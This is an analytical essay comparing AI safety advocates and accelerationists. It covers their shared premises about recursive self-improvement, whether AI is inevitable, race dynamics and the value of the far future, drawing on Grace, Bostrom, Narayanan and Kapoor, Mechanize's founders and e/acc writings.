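Past data do little to settle whether technological progress will stay exponential, as a long argument between two forecasters shows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he thinks each new technology starts a steeper curve, which keeps overall progress exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the whole series is one large S-curve and that we are near its middle. An exponential curve and an S-curve look much alike on the way up. Both methods have produced wrong forecasts. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use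 in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Henry Adams, a historian who extrapolated from coal output, wrote in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini reduce the question about growth to a comparison between *B*, the growth of bottlenecks, and *I*, the growth of innovations that break through them. If *B* > *I*, technology stagnates. If *B* = *I*, it advances steadily. If *B* < *I*, each advance makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating. In support of the skeptics, they cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same progress takes ever more effort. The superintelligence claim depends on AI researchers reversing that trend once there are enough of them.

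Fisher and Severini conclude that these disagreements are philosophical and may never have scientific answers. They add that believing in AGI (artificial general intelligence) can help bring it about. Their warning about deferring to experts is sound. About 68% of respondents to the surveys Bostrom relied on came from conferences run by the pollsters, so they were already likely to take the subject seriously. But Fisher and Severini go too far on growth. Although nobody can measure the shape of all technological history, it is possible to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research this year, and several organisations now try to.

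### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put the question to AI researchers. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

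Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most described AI getting very good at programming, then taking over parts of research, then running whole research cycles. They disagreed about what happens next. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

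The company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of self-improving AI, encouraged by leadership, but one participant said that people who raise the subject in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

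Participants explained the gap differently. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another fail. Sceptics said believers choose to work at these companies and investors reward exaggeration. Both explanations could easily be true, and the interviews can't separate them.

They can't show what AI researchers in general think, either. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people who take the idea seriously were bound to be over-represented. One person devised the categories, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The reasons participants gave are therefore more informative than the counts.

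### The case for a smaller claim

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument for stopping short of superintelligence. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept the general-purpose claim, but they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their reasons, which they restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that September, concern the steps between an advance in the laboratory and a change in the world. Developers have to turn a model's abilities into a working product, users have to learn it, and then organisations and laws have to change, often through collective decisions that no company controls. Each step can happen only so fast. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

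Narayanan and Kapoor intend their argument to hold even if AI can improve itself. A system that redesigns itself can overcome only the limits that better design can fix, and most of the limits they describe lie outside the system. They also doubt that superhuman ability would help much in some of the most important areas. In forecasting elections, for example, they think trained teams with simple tools are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows, so huge amounts of computation would add little. Since AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, people have many chances to steer it.

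Narayanan and Kapoor say that only people in "the Silicon Valley bubble" could call their view sceptical. They have a point. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. This is close to the industrial-revolution claim, though they expect the change to be slow and people to stay in control.

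Farrell, whose essay called the split a religious schism, raises a different objection with three co-authors, that both camps have mistaken what kind of thing a large AI model is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A price, for instance, condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A language model does something similar with the written record, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier job applicants.

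On this view, making the models larger will not turn them into agents with their own purposes, though Farrell and colleagues accept that researchers might one day build artificial agents by other means. They also consider cultural technologies important, since print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) extends the argument and dates the real Singularity to the industrial revolution, two centuries ago. It also makes the testable claim that training these models to do well on average makes them perform worse in rare situations and on "anything genuinely novel".

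### The replies, and the evidence by late 2026

Alexander disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. He mainly argues that the loop of self-improvement will produce systems so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he talks past them, because he treats self-improvement as decisive and they don't.

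They have since conceded a little more. Both sides agreed in the joint statement that "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply, would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. The two sides disagree about whether a company could build it in a laboratory or would need years of slow feedback from the real world. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, and explained why he isn't worried about one. Both sides therefore think self-improvement matters, but they disagree about how likely it is to overcome the outside limits.

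Events have favoured those who expected AI to be more capable. The joint statement's signatories, including the *AI 2027* team, expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Six months after the statement, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). That result is hard to reconcile with the view that models are weakest on anything new. Farrell and colleagues could fairly reply that mathematics is a special case, because proofs can be checked and failed attempts discarded. Their account of what AI does to institutions also doesn't depend on whether models are weak on new problems.

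The length of the tasks that AI can complete has also grown. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Some of the researchers in Field's study put this at one or two hours in mid-2025 and saw 40-hour projects as a future milestone. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours, a figure that *AI 157 Burn the Boats* warns is very noisy.

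The evidence from workplaces is more mixed. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't perform a single job from 2022 "end-to-end" without supervision. AI does far better on single projects, which are a less demanding test than a whole job. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its new model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%.

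Whether AI is speeding up its own development matters most for the superintelligence claim, and the measurements conflict. A comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI progress, cites a check of the *AI 2027* scenario by its own writers. They found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the pace they forecast, but the boost that AI gives to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that a basic measure of model quality, how well models predict unseen text, had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous three years. That is a real acceleration, but the figure doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

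Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position. It forecasts that models will become central to building their successors, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. It still expects the changes to be momentous and destabilising. The evidence to date fits this forecast about as well as it fits Alexander's. Anyone who accepts it can hold the industrial-revolution claim without the superintelligence claim.

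### Accelerationists who don't believe in the transformation

LeCun accepts only part of the shared premise. He opposes the alarm about AI but thinks machines will eventually surpass people in every field. He rejects the runaway loop that would make this happen suddenly, and he denies that larger language models will get there. He is optimistic partly because gradual progress would let people correct failures along the way. MIRI's argument depends more on how capable AI becomes than on how fast it gets there, but most of the urgency in the safety camp comes from the speed.

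Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised a bigger difficulty in May 2026 when he remarked that the hardest-core accelerationists deny that AI is transformative at all. Taken literally, that contradicts the manifesto and e/acc's creed, which both promise enormous change. It makes sense as a description of Washington, where people who want no new rules have good reason to describe AI as one more useful product, since an ordinary technology doesn't seem to need special laws. Sacks's 2025 post fits this pattern, but one post and one insider's remark are too little evidence to tell how common it is.

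In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that AI is probably more significant than most earlier general-purpose technologies, and that none of those was "normal" either. His essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes over research. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. Even so, Ball is wary of regulating early, because he thinks a democratic government is meant to react to what its people want.

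Some people on both the left and the right deny that AI will transform the world. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Ball suggests that many on the left can't admit AI is world-changing because they see the tech industry as "vapid and superficial". He is guessing at his opponents' motives, but the dismissal itself is real, and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* treats Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns about AI's dangers, as an exception to it among left-wing politicians.

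Of the three claims, only the general-purpose claim has support across the whole debate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it too, so it can't be what distinctively unites accelerationists and safety advocates. The industrial-revolution claim is the common ground between safety advocates and the accelerationists who mean what their manifestos say. Only the most radical accelerationists, such as Verdon, share the safety camp's superintelligence claim, including the runaway loop. Verdon and Yudkowsky expect the same future but disagree about what to do about it. Sacks, at least in his public arguments, disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether that future is coming.

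## The shared premise that the technology is hard to stop

Verdon and Yudkowsky also agree that nobody is directing AI development. Verdon thinks it follows the "will of the universe", and Yudkowsky thinks competing companies will continue until governments stop them. But Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, which makes sense only if he believes one is possible. How much they agree therefore depends on what "hard to stop" means.

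### What technological determinism claims

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make it more useful by separating the claims that go under the name. Some are claims that technology develops by a logic of its own, and that inventors, voters and governments can do little to change its course. Others are claims that a technology, once it exists, reshapes society in ways that nobody chose. A person can accept either kind without the other. Someone might think that people adopted the car freely and then found that it had rebuilt their cities. The belief that nobody can stop AI is a claim of the first kind.

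Dafoe treats determinism as a matter of degree, and thinks it looks more true at larger scales. A historian studying one laboratory sees people making choices, but over several centuries the trend hardly seems to depend on those choices.

He also proposes a mechanism called "military-economic adaptationism". Societies compete in war and trade, and those that adopt the technologies that make them rich and strong tend to prevail, so the others copy them or lose. Over time, competition selects those technologies, whether or not most people wanted them. The mechanism depends on competition rather than on some mysterious force inside technology, so much of the pressure would go if the main rivals made an agreement and kept it.

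Research on how technology spreads offers some support for this premise. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. But states get most of their technology from abroad, so their argument is mainly about copying what already exists. A leading AI company, by contrast, has to decide whether to create something that none of its rivals has.

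### The completion conjecture

Some years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) carefully formulated the idea of inevitability in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

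The reasoning is that withholding money from one line of research only delays a capability, because other research continues and eventually either reaches it by another route or improves instruments and understanding so much that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second.

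If superintelligence is possible, as both camps assume, the conjecture implies that someone will eventually be able to build it. It leaves open when this will happen and what people will have learned by then, and Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. A ban that lasted three hundred years and then lapsed would be consistent with the conjecture. A safety advocate can therefore accept the conjecture, and even the ban that MIRI wants need not be permanent.

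### The race argument

AI companies and governments use an argument with a much shorter horizon:

1. Several companies or countries could build very powerful AI.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage.
3. If one of them stops, the others will carry on.
4. It is better for the most careful of them, or the most democratic, to win.

Each competitor then concludes that it should keep going. This is roughly Dafoe's mechanism from a competitor's point of view. Both camps use the argument. The Tech Right applies it to China, and Coxon said people inside Anthropic applied it to China and OpenAI.

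*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the most detailed reply. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote it partly for other safety advocates. In her experience, they had spent years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

Grace tests the argument with a simple game in which two players each choose to build or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice, although both players would do better if neither built. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone may die, a loss of ten units for each player.

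Call the chance of that *p*. Building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, while mutual restraint is worth 0. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10. Grace works through the cases where *p* is 0, 50% and 100%, but her numbers also give the points at which the best choice changes:

| Chance that building kills everyone | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
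|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, each player does best by copying the other. Whether a player should stop therefore depends on the third premise of the race argument, that the others won't stop. That premise is a belief about what other people will do, and talks or inspections could change it.

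Grace says she made up the numbers, and the 45% threshold is sensitive to them. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, building against a restrained rival is the better choice only when the risk is below about 8%. In that version, someone with Hinton's lower estimate of 10% should hold back if others do. MIRI's leaders, who put the risk at over 90%, should hold back whatever anyone else does. The 90% threshold stays the same however bad extinction is, but only because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, that threshold falls too.

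Her more elaborate model lets players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. Working only on safety guarantees losing the race, but it is still the best choice because a rival's fairly safe victory is better than one's own unsafe one. The assumption that half the work carries over is generous, since a reckless company may ignore other people's safety research. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good, but they are good enough to support her claim, which is only that it isn't obvious anyone should race.

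### Capital that drives itself

Land has a more sweeping view of capitalism and technology as one runaway process, in which technology produces profit, profit pays for more technology, and each round makes the next one faster. Engineers call this positive feedback, and it is also what makes a microphone howl when it picks up its own loudspeaker. A thermostat does the reverse and pulls a system back to where it was. Land thinks politics is too slow to do that for modern capitalism. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he tells readers to expect to be "too slow to deal with it coherently".

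He even expects the objections. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes his prediction that humanity will "completely inevitably" see the process as a problem and demand action. He writes that accelerationism's only possible reply is "You're finally saying that now?" This makes the theory very hard to test. A failed attempt to stop AI would confirm it, and he could always say that a successful one hadn't lasted long enough to count.

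*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord, bases the idea on physics. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But the founders also talked as though someone could stop it. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, one speaker sets the movement against people who want to "destroy the techno-capital machine" and give the keys to "a few hall monitors". If the machine were unstoppable, it wouldn't need defenders. Perhaps the speaker meant that one country could destroy its own part of the machine while the rest kept running. That view is reasonable, but it repeats the race argument and gets no further support from the physics.

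A feedback loop can also be real but weak. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk habitually treat any force, however small, as unlimited, so they see a regulation with one gap as worthless and any economic incentive as irresistible. She allows that this may be unfair to them, but the criticism does seem to apply to Land, who describes the direction of the process without estimating how much resistance it could overcome.

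### The tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of the automation company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

Their argument starts from the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on one another. Nobody can make a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate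 that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Societies that had never met also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, taxes and a standing army.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can restrain a technology only when something else does nearly the same job. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They say full automation has no substitute either, because a tool that assists a worker still needs the worker's time, while a company can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. In their view, any country that refused to automate would fall far behind.

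The examples of simultaneous invention show that no single inventor matters much. They are weak evidence about whether an organised attempt could stop an invention, because nobody was trying to stop people from producing aluminium. The founders do cite governments that tried to stop a technology and failed, including Catholic monarchies with the printing press, Britain with exports of industrial machinery, and the United States with encryption in the 1990s. But people could smuggle machine designs and copy software. Training the largest AI models takes many specialised chips, which is why MIRI wants governments to track the hardware. In that respect AI is more like enriched uranium than like encryption. This similarity could weaken as better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it as easily as any other file.

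Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but didn't use it for transport. The Maya had a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long but no carts. Drago argues that a lack of draught animals can't be the whole explanation, because people can push a wheelbarrow. This is good evidence against the claim that useful inventions follow quickly once people have the ingredients. It is weaker evidence against the claim about decisive advantages, since the Spanish conquered the region, though not because they had carts.

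Drago also objects that no evidence could disprove the theory. If people decline a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that it offered no decisive advantage. He has a point, although the founders of Mechanize could answer this objection by saying beforehand which technologies offer one, as they do for AI. His best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and governments and investors spent years creating one, so whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people choose to develop. He is less convincing when he says that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would have no need to work for it. The founders want it to happen sooner, which is consistent with believing that it is inevitable.

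But the inevitability of AI would not be a reason to hurry it. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognize this, because they end with a separate argument that full automation is desirable and will bring medical cures and great wealth. They also concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". The two camps could therefore agree that AI is inevitable and still disagree about how soon it should arrive.

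### Who thinks the future is fixed

Some critics say that both camps are determinists. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups through one text from each: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for scholars who study present harms. It compares each text's vision of the future, its view of society and values, the role it gives science and technology, and how much room it leaves for people to change the outcome.

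Oldenburg and Papyshev find an unexpected similarity between the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They conclude that all three treat the future as "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes. MIRI foresees extinction unless governments act together. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities and researchers change who controls it. Andreessen, they say, rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only way to prosperity.

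Three texts can't show what three movements believe. The texts are also manifestos, written to persuade readers to act now, so some of their similarities may come from the genre. Another reader might have chosen different passages. But the paper also cites broader evidence about governments, from an earlier study in which Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

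There is a bigger problem with the word "unless". A doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Nearly every argument for a policy has this form, including the case for seat belts. It helps to separate two views:

- **Unconditional determinism:** advanced AI will arrive whatever people do.
- **Conditional determinism:** advanced AI will arrive unless people do some particular thing, which is difficult and which they may well not do.

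Land comes closest to holding the unconditional view. MIRI holds the conditional one, since it thinks companies won't stop by themselves but governments could stop them. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic", but they also describe the window for action it leaves open, which is hard to reconcile with fatalism. Andreessen's view is conditional too. He fears stagnation and blames deaths on people who slow AI, which would make no sense if he thought slowing it was impossible.

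The closest match between the camps is between Mechanize's founders and the AI Futures Project, who have almost the same view of what is possible. Mechanize's founders think people can change when the technology arrives but not whether it does. The AI Futures Project thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. They disagree about what to do, since Mechanize's founders want to speed up the technology and the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

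Most people in both camps therefore share the fairly modest view that AI development will continue unless someone makes a large and deliberate effort to stop it, and that one company stopping alone would achieve little. LeCun is an exception, because he expects developers simply to decline to build dangerous AI.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, makes a related charge of determinism against both AI's optimists and its pessimists. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that a guess about superintelligence becomes an assumption that every other policy has to fit around. People then debate how to control a superintelligence they assume is coming, and stop asking what kinds of AI they want at all. This is a fair complaint about plans that take the arrival date as given, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky.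 A footnote cites his article in *Time* as an example of determinism in a pessimistic tone, yet in that article he asks governments to shut AI development down.

The political worry behind the charge is older than this debate. Dotson (2015) treats technological determinism as an antidemocratic way of thinking and extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should be free to try things without asking first. People who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to vote on it. The belief also suits developers who would rather not answer for what they build. It could still be true, though, and the historical record is a better test of that than the motives of the people who hold it.

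### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population), geoengineering and much medical research. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in genetic engineering agreed among themselves to a moratorium, then to rules that prohibited some experiments.

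She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume, since valuable ideas can go unused even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses.

Most of these cases are delays. Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on a huge scale, and the moratorium on genetic engineering was short. Mechanize's founders could accept nearly the whole list, because they already allow for delay. But historians are less likely to notice technologies that people quietly dropped than ones they built, so the record probably understates how often restraint has worked.

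The history of weapons gives mixed evidence on whether a technology can be stopped. The United States built the atomic bomb during a war, partly from fear that Germany would do so first, and the Soviet Union soon followed, which supports the race argument. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments managed to limit the bomb only after it had been invented, which is little comfort to someone who thinks the first superintelligence would be fatal. Bans can also be hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them.

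Human cloning is the hardest case for determinists, and Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently "genuine counterexample". Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and human cloning seemed likely to follow. It hasn't, even though no country can be sure that others will abstain. Grace points out that, without any explicit agreement, countries have held back from cloning people and from altering their genes, although she thinks both could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

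Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that one generation is too short a test. The first point is strong, because a clone of a brilliant physicist would start as a baby and might not become a physicist, while an AI company can sell a new model within weeks of finishing it. Many people also find cloning repugnant, and few would pay for it. With so little demand for cloning, a ban on it is weak evidence about how a ban on AI would fare, since companies already sell AI to millions of people.

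Grace offers an answer to part of this problem. If superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, it has no real value to them. Good information might then be enough to stop them, since they would need no more persuading than people need to avoid eating sand. But this works only on developers who believe the danger is high. A developer who puts the risk at 1% will see a very valuable product, and a single such developer with enough chips could undo everyone else's restraint.

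The second half of the reply, about one generation being too short, supports the safety camp's case more than Mechanize's founders seem to notice. Many safety advocates are asking for little more than a generation without superintelligence, though that might not satisfy MIRI, which thinks the technical problem could take several generations to solve.

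## The shared premise that the far future is at stake

A generation without superintelligence could be a great loss or a trivial one, depending on how much future lies beyond it. In his short 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom tried to estimate how much. His answer rests on two claims that people in both camps have also made. The first is the factual claim that a civilisation from Earth could spread to other stars and last for billions of years. The second is the moral claim that the lives it would contain should weigh heavily in what people decide now.

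### The argument of *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom begins with the energy that stars radiate, unused, into empty space. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If engineers ever learn to build a planet-sized computer at each star, each computer could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each computer could simulate 10²⁵ people, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each person lived for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. His lower estimate does not assume that a computer program could be a person. It puts ten billion biological humans around each star, which still comes to more than ten trillion lives lost a second.

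The moral assumptions are that future lives would be worth living, that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy, and that a good life counts the same whenever it happens. People who aren't utilitarians can accept them too. Someone who cares most about friendship or noble character can reason the same way, as long as they think more of it is better.

So far, the paper's argument supports accelerationism. If bringing a technology forward by one second creates trillions of lives, hardly any other good deed does as much good. But Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would cancel this whole future, while a delay would only postpone its start. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so waiting loses almost nothing if it makes survival even slightly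 more likely. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the settled future would last *T* years and be worth *v* each year, and humanity has a chance *p* of reaching it. Its expected value is *pvT*. Waiting *d* years removes *d* years from the start, so if the wait also raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, it is worthwhile when

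(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, which means *d* < 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since *p* + 0.01 can't be more than 1, the longest acceptable delay is at least 1% of *T*. For a future of a billion years, that is at least 10 million years. If the initial chance of survival is 50%, it is nearly 20 million years.

This result depends on the length of the future and not on its enormous populations, because *v* has dropped out. If civilisation would last 10,000 years anyway, a percentage point of safety justifies about a century of delay, and if it would last 1,000 years, about a decade. The result also depends on counting value equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom thinks his view of the waste is compatible with some discounting of later benefits, but if value counts for 1% less for each year it is postponed, a percentage point of safety justifies only a year or two of delay.

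### How a vast future supports both haste and caution

Two people can accept every step of this argument and still recommend opposite policies, because it doesn't settle whether a delay makes survival more likely. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by at least one chance in a hundred million. A pause that lowers the risk by less than that, or raises it, is a mistake.

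Verdon thinks that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth" and estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI is zero or close to it, according to Émile Torres's Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Given that estimate, Bostrom's reasoning implies that Verdon should hurry. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist who co-founded effective altruism, shares the worry about stagnation and has written that technological stagnation could make extinction more likely. Safety advocates who share his concern still want to slow AI in particular because they think it adds more danger than it removes.

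The answer can also depend on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, the billions of years ahead mostly stop mattering, and the choice is between the risk of dying in a catastrophe and the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom noticed this in 2003 and wrote that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety. He returned to the problem in a 2026 paper.

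Some people reject the premise because they doubt that anyone can act on it. Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, recommends humility because he thinks people are worse at solving problems further from their own experience. He cites the many failures of international development. This objection weakens Bostrom's arithmetic more than it weakens the idea that future people matter. Nobody can tell whether a ten-year pause would change humanity's chances by one in a hundred million, or in which direction. The calculation is a usable guide only for people who think the risk from AI is large, and they have other reasons to worry about it.

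### The thermodynamic argument

The founders of e/acc hope for much the same future, but they argue for it from physics instead of adding up lives. Beff Jezos and bayeslord describe life as matter that has arranged itself to take in free energy (energy that can still do work) and convert it into entropy, roughly a measure of how much energy has become too spread out to use. They take this from the MIT physicist Jeremy England, whose theory of "dissipative adaptation" concerns how matter organises itself when something keeps driving energy through it.

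They go on to argue that the universe favours evolution because living things that copy themselves use more energy, and that intelligence helps these living things find energy faster. They regard companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as itself a form of intelligence. They conclude that the universe tends towards greater and smarter civilisations, and that people should help it along. Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

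England's theory is real physics, so *Effective obfuscation* is too quick to dismiss it as a lure for people who trust whatever sounds scientific. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long essay that works through England's equations, accepts his derivation but objects to how e/acc uses it.

England's result covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive useful energy from outside. The Earth is one, because the Sun shines on it. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, so the theory doesn't predict where the universe is heading. Even on a planet, how likely a state is depends on four things: how much energy it dissipates, how close it is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process leading to it could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies from one route to another. Energy also dissipates without life. Sunlight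 that misses a tree still becomes heat when it warms the soil, and Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, takes in and radiates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, though nothing lives there.

The essay also compares a growing colony of bacteria with a black hole. Throwing the bacteria's food into any realistic black hole left by a star would produce more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it and multiply, so a person who wanted to maximise entropy would have little reason to value civilisation. A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England warned that his theory should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because the reality is more complicated.

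A change of wording in the founders' text hides the moral step. They say that matter turns free energy into entropy when they explain the physics, but that civilisation turns it into "utility" when they state e/acc's aim. Utility here means whatever is useful or good for somebody, which is not a physical quantity, so the claim about civilisation needs a moral argument that the physics can't provide.

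Philosophers call this a leap from "is" to "ought". Nature used to kill a large share of children, and people were right to fight it. If the tendency towards greater civilisations were a law like gravity, nobody would need a movement to obey it, and if people can resist it, they need a reason not to. One reply on e/acc's behalf is that cultures whose values favour growth outlast the others, so people will eventually come to believe they ought to pursue growth. That might be a good prediction, but it gives no reason to think the surviving values would be right, and the same reasoning would have vindicated any conquering empire that lasted long enough.

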